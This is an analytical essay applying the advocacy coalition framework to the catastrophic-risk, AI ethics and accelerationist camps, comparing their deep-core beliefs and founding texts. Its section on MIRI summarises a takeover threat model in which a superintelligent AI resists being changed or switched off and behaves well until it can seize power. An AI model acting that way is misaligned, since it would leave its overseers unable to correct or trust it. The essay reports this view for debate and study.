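# The deep-core beliefs that divide the catastrophic-risk, AI ethics and accelerationist camps

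## What are deep-core beliefs, and who are the three camps?

Three loose camps dominate the public argument over how governments should treat artificial intelligence (AI). The catastrophic-risk camp fears above all that advanced AI could kill or permanently disempower very many people. The AI ethics camp cares first about the harm that AI and its makers do now, especially to people with little power. Accelerationists believe that faster AI development does the most good and that restraint is the greater danger. The camps fight over bills, executive orders and research money. Those fights reflect wider disagreements about whether new technology usually improves life, whether markets or states deserve trust, and whose welfare and knowledge count.

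Political scientists call convictions of that breadth deep-core beliefs. The term comes from the advocacy coalition framework (ACF), a theory of policymaking that Paul Sabatier and Hank Jenkins-Smith developed in the 1980s. In their account, competing groups make policy, and shared beliefs hold each group together. They first used the theory to explain US environmental policy, and other scholars have since applied it to many countries and subjects. Scholars still use and revise it, and *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) collects new work on it. The theory is useful for understanding the AI camps mainly because it separates the beliefs people will bargain over from those they almost never give up.

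### Subsystems, coalitions and the devil shift

In *The advocacy coalition framework*, Weible and Nohrstedt trace the theory to several frustrations. Policy scholars of the time relied on a model in which a problem passes through stages, but the model did not explain what caused what. Others borrowed from microeconomics the assumption that people calculate everything rationally. Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith instead assumed that people have limited attention and filter what they see and hear through their beliefs. They also wanted to know what role scientific information plays in political fights that last for years.

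Their unit of study is the policy subsystem, meaning the people and institutions that regularly try to influence one policy field in one territory. A city's water policy, for example, is a subsystem within a regional and a national one, and it overlaps with the city's transport policy. Anyone who tries to influence the field belongs to the subsystem, including scientists, consultants and journalists as well as legislators and lobbyists. AI policy in the United States has similar overlaps. State legislatures work on it at the same time as Congress, and decisions about where to build data centres tie it to energy policy.

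Inside a subsystem, actors form advocacy coalitions, whose members must both share basic beliefs about the policy field and coordinate their action over years. Coordination can be weak, as when groups swap information or adjust their plans to suit a common goal, or strong, as when they draw up a plan and carry it out together. Weible and Nohrstedt report that subsystems usually contain between one and five coalitions, and that a single coalition sometimes dominates for long periods against a disorganised opposition. They advise researchers to watch a field for ten years or more before drawing conclusions, but the mass public argument about AI dates only from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

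Political cooperation takes effort, and each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Weible and Nohrstedt give three reasons why coalitions form anyway. People who already agree find it easier to work together, weak coordination takes little effort, and people in bitter conflicts overestimate the threat they face, which makes doing nothing seem more harmful. Sabatier called this last tendency the devil shift, in which people see their opponents as more powerful and more malicious than they are. He proposed that this happens because people remember losses more than gains, so each defeat makes their opponents seem more threatening.

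In *Advocacy Coalitions' Diffuse and Discrete Emotion-Belief Expressions*, Scheetz, Fullerton and colleagues examined 506 statements from news coverage of a dispute over a power line in Southern California. The line is more than 250 miles long and carries renewable energy. Most people involved favoured it, but two coalitions formed over its route, mainly over three miles through the city of Chino Hills. Negative emotions distinguished the coalitions more strongly than positive ones did. The study did not test the devil shift itself, and people quoted in newspapers are angrier than most. Still, the finding is a reason to read AI polemics cautiously. If the devil shift operates in AI debates too, accelerationists' estimates of how much influence "doomers" have are unreliable, and so are safety campaigners' portraits of accelerationists.

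Most research with the framework concerns mature subsystems. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems*, studied young ones, where the issue is new, no policy deals with it, and there is confusion about which level of government should act. They expect beliefs there to be fluid and poorly connected. They also expect people to coordinate with those who disagree with them about as readily as with those who agree, because a common opponent or a partner's money can matter as much as shared beliefs. Earlier work on young subsystems points to coalitions of convenience, which are alliances for one goal between actors whose beliefs otherwise differ.

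AI policy partly fits that description. It already has laws and executive orders, so it is past the earliest stage, and Ingold and colleagues treat maturity as a matter of degree. But one of the loudest American disputes, over federal preemption (a federal law overriding state laws on the same subject), is about which level of government should act.

### Three tiers of belief

Sabatier and his later co-author Christopher Weible gave the standard account of the tiers in the chapter *The advocacy coalition framework* (2007). The top tier, the deep core, consists of general assumptions about human nature, the priority of values such as liberty and equality, whose welfare counts most, the proper roles of markets and government, and who should take part in public decisions. The left-right scale belongs at this level. People carry these beliefs into nearly every policy field, including schools,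 rivers and software.

Policy-core beliefs are judgements about one whole field, such as how serious its problems are, what causes them, whose interests deserve priority, and what government should broadly do. Secondary beliefs are narrower still and concern a particular rule, budget or instrument. An example is a belief about whether a regulator should set a threshold for AI training runs at 10^26 computing operations, the figure in the 2023 US executive order on AI.

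Sabatier and Weible expect the deep core to be very stable because people acquire most of it in childhood. The filter also keeps it stable, since people who judge new evidence by an existing belief will seldom find evidence that overturns it. Policy-core beliefs are somewhat easier to change because experience within the field can weaken them, and secondary beliefs are the easiest to revise. Some of the theory's main predictions follow from this ordering. The line-up of allies and opponents in a major controversy should stay stable for a decade or so, and an actor under pressure should give up secondary positions before admitting a weakness in the policy core. Weible and Nohrstedt describe the evidence for these predictions as mixed.

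Beliefs in different tiers do not always match, as an example from Sabatier and Weible shows. Conservatives in general prefer markets to government, but some accept government regulation of water pollution because a factory that pollutes a river harms people downstream, and the market does not compensate them. These conservatives keep their deep-core preference for markets while holding a policy-core belief that government should regulate water pollution. On that subject, they can join a coalition with people whose general politics they dislike.

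In AI, for example, an investor who distrusts government on principle might come to think that companies racing to build powerful AI will put everyone else at risk of disaster. That investor might support licensing for the largest AI systems while opposing most other regulation. A second investor who has the same deep-core beliefs but thinks the risk is imaginary would oppose licensing too.

Coalitions are defined by shared policy-core beliefs. The deep core limits which policy-core beliefs a person is likely to hold but does not fix them, so people with different deep-core beliefs may still form an alliance. Judging how often such alliances last requires evidence from other policy fields. Researchers also struggle to say where one tier ends and the next begins, as Scheetz and colleagues and Ingold and colleagues both acknowledge. For instance, "whose welfare counts" appears in both the deep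 core and the policy core, and faith in technology has no entry of its own on the 2007 list.

### The camps in late 2026

One of the fuller descriptions of the camps is Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, which began as a talk for journalists. Justen discloses at the outset that he works at a journalism centre that takes money from Coefficient Giving, a foundation central to the catastrophic-risk camp. This may bias his portraits of the other camps, though he is frank about the quarrels within the one nearest to him.

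**The catastrophic-risk camp** has the longest history. Justen traces it to the mid-1990s and the Extropians mailing list, a forum for technology enthusiasts where a teenage Eliezer Yudkowsky became a prominent voice. Yudkowsky later grew alarmed about AI. His writing gained a following on LessWrong, a web forum devoted to clear reasoning, and he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The camp also grew out of effective altruism, a movement that uses reason and evidence to try to do the most good. Many of its leading figures adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a leading moral priority because so many people may live in it. Extinction would prevent all those lives, and by 2019 these figures ranked rogue AI as the gravest extinction threat of the century. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy and funded mainly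 by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, has put more than $530 million into the problem since 2016.

The camp widened after ChatGPT. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, publicly supported it, and its concerns grew to include mass unemployment and concentrated power as well as extinction. Its demands vary. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. Yudkowsky replied that a pause was not enough and that the work should stop. His colleague Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warned in 2025 that time to prevent a disaster was running out (KPBS, 2025). Others in the camp ask for domestic regulation and strict controls on the export of advanced chips to China.

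By 2026 the campaigners had turned to the general public. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described safety groups courting popular science presenters on YouTube and TikTok, and reported that some advocates sought an immediate halt to all work on superintelligent AI. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, got 1.6 million views from one paid collaboration, compared with just over 8,000 from all the videos on its own channel in 2025 and 2026.

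Anthropic, the AI company that seven former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, divides the camp. People around Yudkowsky consider it hypocritical for building the technology it warns about. People around Coefficient Giving more often see it as a cautious company that can do safety research at the frontier and raise the alarm if something goes wrong. In September 2026, an employee who had worked there for four months did raise an alarm, warning that AI could end humanity. The warning drew 142 million views on the social network X, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

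**The AI ethics camp** grew out of research in the mid-2010s on bias in automated systems, including work in 2016 on racial bias in facial recognition and in tools that courts use for sentencing. Its best-known figure, Timnit Gebru, studied bias at Google until the company fired her in 2020, and later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Justen also names Margaret Mitchell, Meredith Whittaker and Joy Buolamwini. The camp has its own academic conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, and a policy organization, the AI Now Institute. Its ideas shaped the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the Biden White House issued in 2022.

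Members of the AI ethics camp want governments to act on discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of the workers who label data. More recently, they have also sought action on AI's use of water and energy and its makers' use of copyrighted work. Like the catastrophic-risk camp, they favour regulation, but the two camps see the technology differently. According to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, members of the ethics camp tend to think AI's progress is overstated, and have often dismissed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most tasks, as science fiction or a scam. Justen thinks the camp has merged into a broader left-leaning opposition to AI in its present form. He calls this opposition "Bluesky AI", a slightly dismissive label taken from the social network where it gathers.

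**The accelerationist camp** is the youngest. Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, appeared on X in late 2022, when an anonymous account, BasedBeffJezos, announced a philosophy drawn from thermodynamics. It holds that the universe favours civilisations that capture more energy, and that AI is the next step. The investor Marc Andreessen and Garry Tan, head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, spread milder versions. The camp's practical concerns are that governments will use AI rules to gather power, that large companies will use talk of safety to shut out small ones and open-source developers, and that every delay means more deaths and fewer discoveries.

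Fewer people call themselves e/acc now than in 2024, but the outlook survives in what Justen calls the Tech Right. This group gained power in the second Trump administration through figures such as David Sacks, whom Trump made his AI and crypto czar. Its chief demand has been to stop the states from regulating AI. The Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025, and a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed that autumn. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold broadband money from states with "onerous" rules. But by March 2026 he was accepting some regulation on child safety and electricity prices, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, while American dominance in AI remained the goal.

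"Camp" is a safer word for these groups than "coalition", because Sabatier's definition of a coalition requires coordinated action over years. Justen requires only that members of a tribe share assumptions, feel some camaraderie, and have funders, forums or events in common. The Tech Right came closest to meeting Sabatier's requirement in 2025, when it made three linked attempts at a single policy in six months. The catastrophic-risk camp has the money and the organisations, but its members disagree about whether the most safety-minded AI company should exist.

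### One founding text for each camp

In *The Stories We Govern By* (2025), Ninell Oldenburg and Gleb Papyshev compare the camps directly, using one text to represent each: MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) and DAIR's *Research Philosophy* (2022). They treat each text as an example of a "sociotechnical imaginary", Sheila Jasanoff's term for a shared picture of a future that people hope to reach through science and technology. They compare the texts on four points: what the future society looks like; who wins and loses in it, and which values come first; whether AI is part of a long history of progress or a break with it; and whether people have any real power to change AI's course.

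| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision of the future | Extinction or disempowerment, unless states halt or strictly control AI development | Growing abundance, with no material problem beyond technology's reach | Technology that serves marginalised communities, who may refuse harmful systems |
| Social order and values | Safety and survival, which AI companies do not take seriously enough | Free markets, ambition and merit, with builders as the heroes | Solidarity, shared authorship and a redistribution of power |
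| Science and technology | Capable of great progress, and of escaping human control | The engine of material and moral progress | Political through and through, and answerable to community needs |
| Who can change the course | Governments acting together, in a short window | Entrepreneurs in free markets | Communities organising from below |

The table condenses Oldenburg and Papyshev's readings. Several rows are close to items on Sabatier and Weible's list. Andreessen's trust in markets and DAIR's insistence that affected communities help direct research are general convictions about how to run a society, and neither depends on any fact about AI. The central claim of MIRI's text, by contrast, is a forecast of what a machine smarter than people would do, which people of almost any political view could accept or reject.

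Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three texts present the future as settled unless people adopt the author's remedy, whether the default is catastrophe, plenty created by markets or deeper inequality. They call this determinism and blame it for narrowing the choices that governments consider. Their finding is persuasive as a description of tone, but "determinism" is too strong a word. A writer who predicts disaster unless governments sign a treaty is making a conditional forecast, and would have little reason to publish it if the outcome were fixed. DAIR's view that AI will entrench inequality unless communities resist is also conditional. Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves advocate a "pragmatic" style of governance that proceeds by trial and measured results, and the claim that all three camps share an error helps their case.

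The study's design has limits, some of which Oldenburg and Papyshev concede. They present it as a snapshot and say that it does not cover every position. It uses one text per camp, so it cannot show how much a camp's members disagree among themselves. MIRI's views are at the severe end of its camp, far from those of people who work on safety inside AI companies. Andreessen speaks only for himself, and they chose him partly because accelerationists have few formal organisations. DAIR's document explains how its researchers intend to work, so it is hard to compare with the other two texts, which are about the fate of civilisation. People who write manifestos also deliberately emphasise their differences. Oldenburg and Papyshev do not report having a second reader check their interpretations, as Scheetz and colleagues did for a fifth of their articles.

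They also sorted the groups by view of AI risk, which in Sabatier's terms is a policy-core belief. The comparison can therefore show that three prominent authors who disagree about AI also hold different general convictions, but not that those convictions caused the disagreement or that most people in each camp share them.

### More than two sides, and more than three

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause gathered more than 30,000 signatures. It also drew an angry response from researchers who study AI's present harms, who thought it gave too much attention to speculation. Commentators came to describe the exchange as a war between "ethics" and "safety". Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) reject that description in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*. They argue that the two stereotypes overlap, that each hides disagreement within the group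 it describes, and that many people combine views that neither stereotype allows.

They base their case on the number of separate questions people disagree about: whether AI will soon do most economically useful work, whether intelligence can be quantified, whether the power of AI companies is undemocratic, whether openly released models are dangerous, and whether competition leaves developers any real choice. A person's answer to one of these questions does not determine their answer to the others. The disagreements also don't follow political lines, since some people on both the left and the right take the risk of uncontrollable AI seriously while others on both sides dismiss it. Bristow and colleagues also list other groups with their own outlooks, including security professionals, open-source developers, libertarians and the majority of the world's people, who live outside the rich countries.

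They accept that the two sides have real differences. They think the deepest may be over how likely an AI is to escape human control, and they also find differences in values and academic culture. But they find much common ground too. People on both sides want stronger regulation, support many of the same proposals, think that technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and worry that design flaws built in today will be hard to remove later.

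Adding the accelerationists repairs one omission in the two-camp division but leaves the rest. Bristow and colleagues offer no survey, though, and they allow that positions on many of these questions may correlate with the familiar divide. The camps are a fair summary, with exceptions, if that correlation is strong, but mostly a habit of journalists if it is weak. ACF researchers usually settle such questions by surveying the people active in a field and seeing how their answers cluster, as Ingold and colleagues did for three policy issues in Switzerland. Until somebody does the same for AI, the camps are best treated as poles, useful for locating people who mostly stand between them. Bristow and colleagues also worry that people who hear about two warring sides will pick one, and so make the description true.

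Many well-known people don't fit neatly into any of the three camps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton argue that AI is a "normal technology", transformative in the way electricity was, and reject both the utopian and the apocalyptic stories. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, opposes the Tech Right and distrusts the AI companies, but he speaks for a religious and nationalist base that has little in common with the ethics camp. In a June 2026 interview with Qureshi, the writer Jasmine Sun described a wider group of "AI populists" who see AI as the latest way for corporate elites to gather power. Most of them protest or vote against data centres. A few people have turned to violence, including one who threw a petrol bomb at the house of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

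Others draw on two camps. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024) reported that Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, and said that otherwise things will go "really, really great". In the same article, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li uses the phrase "catastrophic risks", which belongs to one camp, for misinformation, lost jobs, bias and breaches of privacy, which are the concerns of another. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* described Silicon Valley's AI factions as fairly fluid, even where they appear to contradict one another, and added that insiders sometimes disagree on basic definitions.

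In 1998 Yudkowsky wrote that the interim meaning of life should be to reach the singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence, "as fast as possible". Three years later he was working on how to make such a machine friendly, but he never found an answer that satisfied him, and he now wants work on such machines stopped. Many in the catastrophic-risk camp, which he helped to found, still like technology in general, and Justen says the typical safety advocate enjoys riding in a driverless taxi.

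## Does technology make the world better by default?

Technological optimism is the belief that new technology improves life on the whole and solves the problems it creates. Accelerationists apply this belief to all technology, including AI. Many people in the catastrophic-risk camp share it but make an exception for advanced AI that nobody has built yet. The AI ethics camp is much less confident. Its members expect technology to serve the people who fund and design it unless others intervene.

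### Growth and the cost of delay

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) bases the accelerationist case on economic growth. He believes that "everything good is downstream of growth", and that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because developed societies are losing population and resource use has limits, he argues, only technology can keep growth going. He also believes that more technology can solve any material problem, whether nature or technology caused it. He sees AI as the most general problem solver and says it could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so he calls the deaths caused by slowing it down "a form of murder".

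Even if every good thing depends on growth, some growth may still be bad. Andreessen half concedes this when he quotes the economist Paul Collier, who said that growth is no cure-all but that a lack of it is a "kill-all". Andreessen's evidence that technology can solve any problem is a list of successes, including the Green Revolution against hunger, electric light against darkness and vaccines against pandemics. The list omits problems that technology has failed to solve, and one entry, the internet as the cure for isolation, is disputable.

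Andreessen's best evidence is the retreat from nuclear power. In 1973 President Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants by the year 2000, but the United States did not build them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, the idea that people should hold back a new technology until they have good reason to think it safe. He considers the retreat perhaps the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Whether or not he is right about its scale, the example shows why the harm from caution is harder to notice than the harm from a reactor accident, since nobody can name the people whom cleaner power would have saved.

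Andreessen's charge of murder, however, leaves out any deaths that faster AI development might cause. About 60 million people die each year, out of a world population of roughly 8 billion. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of these deaths, so that a year's delay would cause 60 million deaths. Counting only people alive today, the delay would still prevent as many expected deaths as it caused if it lowered the chance of human extinction by 0.75 percentage points (60 million divided by 8 billion). His conclusion therefore holds only if the risk is tiny or delay does little to reduce it.

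Many accelerationists do think the risk is tiny. A contributor to *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong discussion, describes most followers of effective accelerationism as apolitical people who like new technology and consider a rogue AI extremely unlikely. To them, a ban on AI looks like a ban on penicillin. On this account, their moral outrage at a ban depends on their low estimate of the risk, and someone with the same values and a higher estimate would reach the opposite conclusion.

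Leicht wants accelerationism to survive as a political force, but in *Failing the Future*, written about 15 months into Trump's second term, he argued that it was losing ground. He urged its supporters to accept that they must manage AI's dangers, real and perceived, or lose to a populist backlash. An accelerationist could take that advice and still believe everything Andreessen writes about growth.

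### Effective accelerationism's appeal to physics

Andreessen lists two pseudonymous Twitter accounts, @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord, among the "patron saints" of his outlook. Beff Jezos is Guillaume Verdon, who runs a company called Extropic. Their movement, e/acc, began slightly before late 2022, the date Justen gives. Beff Jezos introduced it on Twitter in May 2022, according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, and Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) published its founding notes in July. The name began partly as a joke about effective altruism. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of a conversation with Andreessen, Beff recalled deciding to "troll them a bit".

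In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Beff starts from physics. Drawing on Jeremy England's work, he argues that matter tends to rearrange itself to capture and use up energy, and that the universe heavily favours futures in which matter does this more effectively. Life is one such arrangement. Evolution improves it, and intelligence finds new sources of energy faster than evolution can. He treats companies and states as larger organisms that compete for resources, so he sees capitalism as a form of intelligence that directs resources to whatever helps civilisation grow. He concludes that people should help this process along, which he calls following the "will of the universe".

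His second argument, against central control, comes from biology. According to Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, a population's average fitness rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. If all members are equally fit, selection can't raise the average. Beff infers that regulation slows progress because it makes firms and technologies more alike. But the theorem is about organisms that pass on inherited traits, which companies resemble only loosely. Fitness in the theorem also means reproductive success, and a product can spread quickly without improving anyone's life.

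The argument from physics has the same weakness. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* accuses the movement of the naturalistic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that something is good because it is natural. One reader of Beff's notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants the nutrients in her body back. The forum contributor says e/acc supporters tend to reply that anyone who fights the universe will lose. *E/acc rising*, by Santiago Cortés, quotes a similar claim from an e/acc manifesto, that the engine of technocapitalism "cannot be stopped". If that were true, regulators could do little lasting harm, and the movement would have little reason to oppose them.

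Beff and Andreessen also disagree about who should benefit. Andreessen insists that technology and markets serve human beings, and he looks forward to a population of 50 billion or more. Beff calls himself a post-humanist and has no particular allegiance to biological life. He thinks intelligence will have to move into non-biological forms to reach the stars. He expects conscious minds to outcompete unconscious ones, so he thinks the future will contain conscious beings, but he could call that future better even if none of them were human.

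### MIRI's exception for superintelligence

Andreessen writes that people are, have been and always will be the masters of technology. MIRI's *The Problem* argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, would end that mastery. MIRI's researchers see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went from never having won a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best within a year. They expect any AI that can carry out long and difficult projects to pursue its goals persistently and work around obstacles. Developers train such systems rather than design their inner workings, so they cannot reliably choose those goals. An ASI with the wrong goals would treat people's attempts to change it or switch it off as obstacles, and would compete with people for resources.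 MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively.

None of these steps is an objection to technology in general. MIRI expects that a safe way to build such AI exists in principle, though finding it might take generations of researchers, and it wants governments to halt progress towards ASI until it is found. It says that even the stubborn pursuit of goals would be welcome in a machine with good goals. Yudkowsky's early enthusiasm for the singularity and the fans of driverless taxis Justen mentions are only anecdotal evidence of a wider optimism, but they fit MIRI's reason for singling out ASI, which is based on how technology normally improves.

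Engineers build something, watch it fail and fix it. Aircraft became safe largely because investigators studied crashes and manufacturers changed their designs. Modern AI development also proceeds by repeated failure, as MIRI points out. The method works only if people survive the failure and the faulty machine does not resist repair, and MIRI expects neither condition to hold for an ASI with the wrong goals. It thinks that many of the relevant faults will not appear while AI is too weak to be dangerous, so developers will have to prevent them on the "first critical try". It also thinks that tests beforehand could not settle whether the AI is safe, and compares them to giving someone power in a board game, while they know you are watching, to find out whether they would abuse real power.

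If MIRI is right, Andreessen's list of past successes is weak evidence about ASI, because people survived the failures of every technology on it. The two also disagree about comparative advantage, David Ricardo's theory that even someone who is best at everything gains by trading with others, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. Andreessen infers that people will always have work, whatever machines can do. MIRI answers that the theory fails once the stronger party gains more by overpowering the weaker one than by trading. After the car was invented, for example, people turned surplus horses into glue rather than continuing to trade with them. Andreessen's argument assumes a properly free market, in which nobody can take what others have, and MIRI doubts that an ASI would respect one.

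MIRI's argument is weaker if AI improves gradually. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Problem*, one commenter estimated that a takeover would be about a third as likely if researchers had three years to work with roughly human-level AI before it became clearly superintelligent. Developers could use those years to make mistakes and learn from them. MIRI would reply that a capable AI with bad goals would behave well until it could seize power, so its good behaviour during those years would prove little. The disagreement is about whether ASI's errors would be uncorrectable, so someone could reject MIRI's argument and still agree that uncorrectable errors call for exceptional caution.

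Some accelerationists think markets would make the correction. A commenter on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, also on LessWrong, said the two sides differ mainly over whether markets tend to align AI with human interests on their own.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, takes a position between MIRI's and Andreessen's. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he writes that opponents of technology see safety behind us and dystopia ahead, while accelerationists see danger behind and utopia ahead. Buterin also sees danger behind us, but several paths ahead, some good and some bad. He agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm. But he regards AI as fundamentally different from other technologies, and he does not expect the pursuit of profit to lead to the good paths by itself.

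Buterin's alternative is defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) describes as decentralised, democratic and differentiated. "Differentiated" means that people should choose what to accelerate, favouring protective technologies, such as better vaccines and more secure software, over those that help an attacker. This view is still optimistic about technology, since it relies mostly on new inventions to counter dangerous ones, but it holds that a good result depends on people deliberately aiming for it.

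Buterin supports his optimism with the history of pollution. One generation of technology caused smog, acid rain and damage to the ozone layer, and later technology and effort reduced them. MIRI's objection applies here too, because those problems built up over years and left people alive to respond. Defence helps against an AI disaster only if it is ready before the disaster starts, and defences against some kinds of attack may be harder to build than the attacks themselves.

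Buterin would accept some delay. Coinlive reports his view that reaching AGI in eight years would be safer than reaching it in four. He thinks a four-year delay is worthwhile and a 400-year delay unacceptable, but he doubts that humanity can choose the slower path. MIRI would want a much longer delay and can imagine the work taking generations. Beff objects to slowing down. He and Buterin debated in March 2026 on a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* (2026), mainly about whether people can steer acceleration. If Beff's physics meant that they could not, d/acc would be a waste of effort.

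The essay won approval from both sides. An interviewer at 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation close to effective altruism, said it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account devoted to AI extinction risk had ever shared approvingly. Their agreement may be shallow, since each could like a different half of the essay. Still, an essay that began by doubting the value of technology would probably not have pleased both.

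### Purposes built into technology, and the case for refusal

Buterin asks which technologies people should speed up. DAIR cares just as much about who makes that choice, and it accepts deciding to build nothing as a legitimate answer. Both of DAIR's positions rest on the view, which Oldenburg and Papyshev found in its research philosophy, that technology is never politically neutral.

The reasoning is roughly that somebody decides what problem a system will address, which records it will learn from and what will count as success, and those decisions tend to favour the people who can afford to build it. For example, a company making software that screens job applicants may define success as quick, cheap hiring and train the software on employers' past hiring records. If those employers passed over certain groups, the software will probably do the same, even if nobody intends it to. Bristow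 and colleagues attribute a similar view to the stereotypical AI ethicist, who regards AI's harms as symptoms of prejudice and inequality that technology reflects and amplifies. By this reasoning, new technology in an unequal society will tend to increase inequality unless somebody prevents it.

Advocates of refusal also argue that improving a system with a harmful purpose makes the harm worse. A tool for tracking peaceful protesters, for example, does more damage as it becomes more accurate, so a better version won't solve the problem. This contradicts Andreessen's belief that more technology can fix whatever technology breaks. But DAIR does not reject all technology. It wants communities to help create systems that serve them.

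Andreessen answers the claim that technology mostly benefits its makers by citing the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only about 2% of the economic value they create, while the other 98% goes to the rest of society. People who innovate for their own gain can therefore still benefit others. But the estimate does not show how the 98% is divided. For example, a hiring tool may save employers a great deal of money and give a rejected job applicant nothing.

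DAIR's argument is strongest when one organisation uses a system on people who cannot avoid it, as courts do with sentencing tools. It is weaker for a technology like electric light, which millions of buyers can use for their own purposes. General-purpose AI can be used in either way, so the strength of the argument depends on who is using it and on whom.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres argue that the catastrophic-risk and accelerationist camps, though hostile to each other, come from the same family of ideas. They call it TESCREAL, after transhumanism (the use of technology to surpass human limits), extropianism (a libertarian form of transhumanism from the 1990s), singularitarianism (the expectation of a singularity), cosmism (the hope of spreading through and remaking the cosmos), LessWrong-style rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Bristow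 and colleagues report that some critics in the ethics camp also trace these ideas to eugenics and argue that this origin undermines the moral and intellectual legitimacy of AI alignment work.

There is good evidence that the catastrophic-risk and accelerationist camps have overlapping origins. Yudkowsky came from the Extropians, and both camps draw on the idea of a singularity. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of the field, traces the term to John von Neumann in the 1950s and its popularity to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge. Vinge built on I. J. Good's idea of an "intelligence explosion", in which machines improve themselves faster and faster, and warned that it might cause human extinction. Others who believed in the singularity at the time were less worried. MIRI cites Good's explosion as a danger, while Andreessen wants to fulfil Ray Kurzweil's related law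 of accelerating returns and Beff wants to bring forward a "technocapital singularity".

Older enthusiasts also found e/acc familiar. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* welcomed the movement and agreed with Beff that people should align themselves with the will of the universe and eventually leave biology behind to become "cosmic engineers", a view close to pure cosmism.

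But each camp also has other origins. Beff credits Nick Land, the philosopher of accelerationism, with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and he contrasts e/acc with transhumanism, which he thinks is too attached to the human form. Many of Andreessen's "patron saints" are free-market economists such as Hayek and Friedman. In the catastrophic-risk camp, Hinton and Bengio came to the subject through decades of mainstream AI research.

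According to Bristow and colleagues, critics of the thesis object that it lumps distinct ideas together and unfairly accuses safety researchers of following a corrupt ideology. The critics add that preventing an AI catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its early advocates believed. They are right on that last point, because the strength of MIRI's argument about uncorrectable errors doesn't depend on who wrote it. The origins of a group's ideas can still explain why it finds certain questions natural and overlooks others, and can be a reason to check its assumptions carefully.

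The two camps share some beliefs today. MIRI, Andreessen and Beff all think that machines can far exceed human intelligence and that this would transform civilisation. Many in the ethics camp doubt this. The three disagree about whether the result would be good by default, and Beff, unlike the other two, does not mind much whether humans remain. Yudkowsky has held both the eager and the fearful view at different times, so a TESCREAL background does not determine which view a person holds.

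Two other critics offer simpler versions of the charge. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* treats effective altruism and e/acc as a thin philosophical coating on Silicon Valley's usual impulses. A writer for Unchained, a cryptocurrency outlet, calls them branches of a single Silicon Valley ideology that leads to authoritarianism. Tracing the two camps' intellectual ancestry cannot establish these claims about present motives and consequences. Evidence of how the camps now use their money and influence would be a better test.

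### How far each pair of camps agrees

Of the three camps, catastrophic-risk and accelerationist are the closest in their views on technology in general. An accelerationist and a typical safety advocate could agree about vaccines, driverless cars and the serious harm needless delay can do, and both expect AI to become extraordinarily powerful. In Sabatier's terms, they share much of a deep-core belief but hold opposite policy-core beliefs about one technology, AI, so under his theory they would belong to opposing coalitions on that subject. The agreement is weaker with Beff's wing of e/acc, because few safety advocates would accept a future without people.

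The catastrophic-risk and ethics camps agree that advanced AI will not turn out well by default, and that the right decision is sometimes not to build. Both support restraint on the most powerful systems, and MIRI's call to halt ASI is as much a refusal to build as anything DAIR proposes. But they disagree about why restraint is necessary and when it should end. MIRI would lift its ban once scientists agreed that they could build ASI without destroying humanity. DAIR would still ask who benefits from it, and it asks the same about ordinary software that could never threaten humanity.

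The ethics and accelerationist camps agree least. Andreessen puts "tech ethics" on his list of hostile ideas, and DAIR rejects the market-led growth that he celebrates. Unlike MIRI, both camps generally think that people, not machines, will remain in control of technology. Andreessen finds that reassuring, but the ethics camp sees the people in control as the problem.

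## Should markets or governments steer AI?

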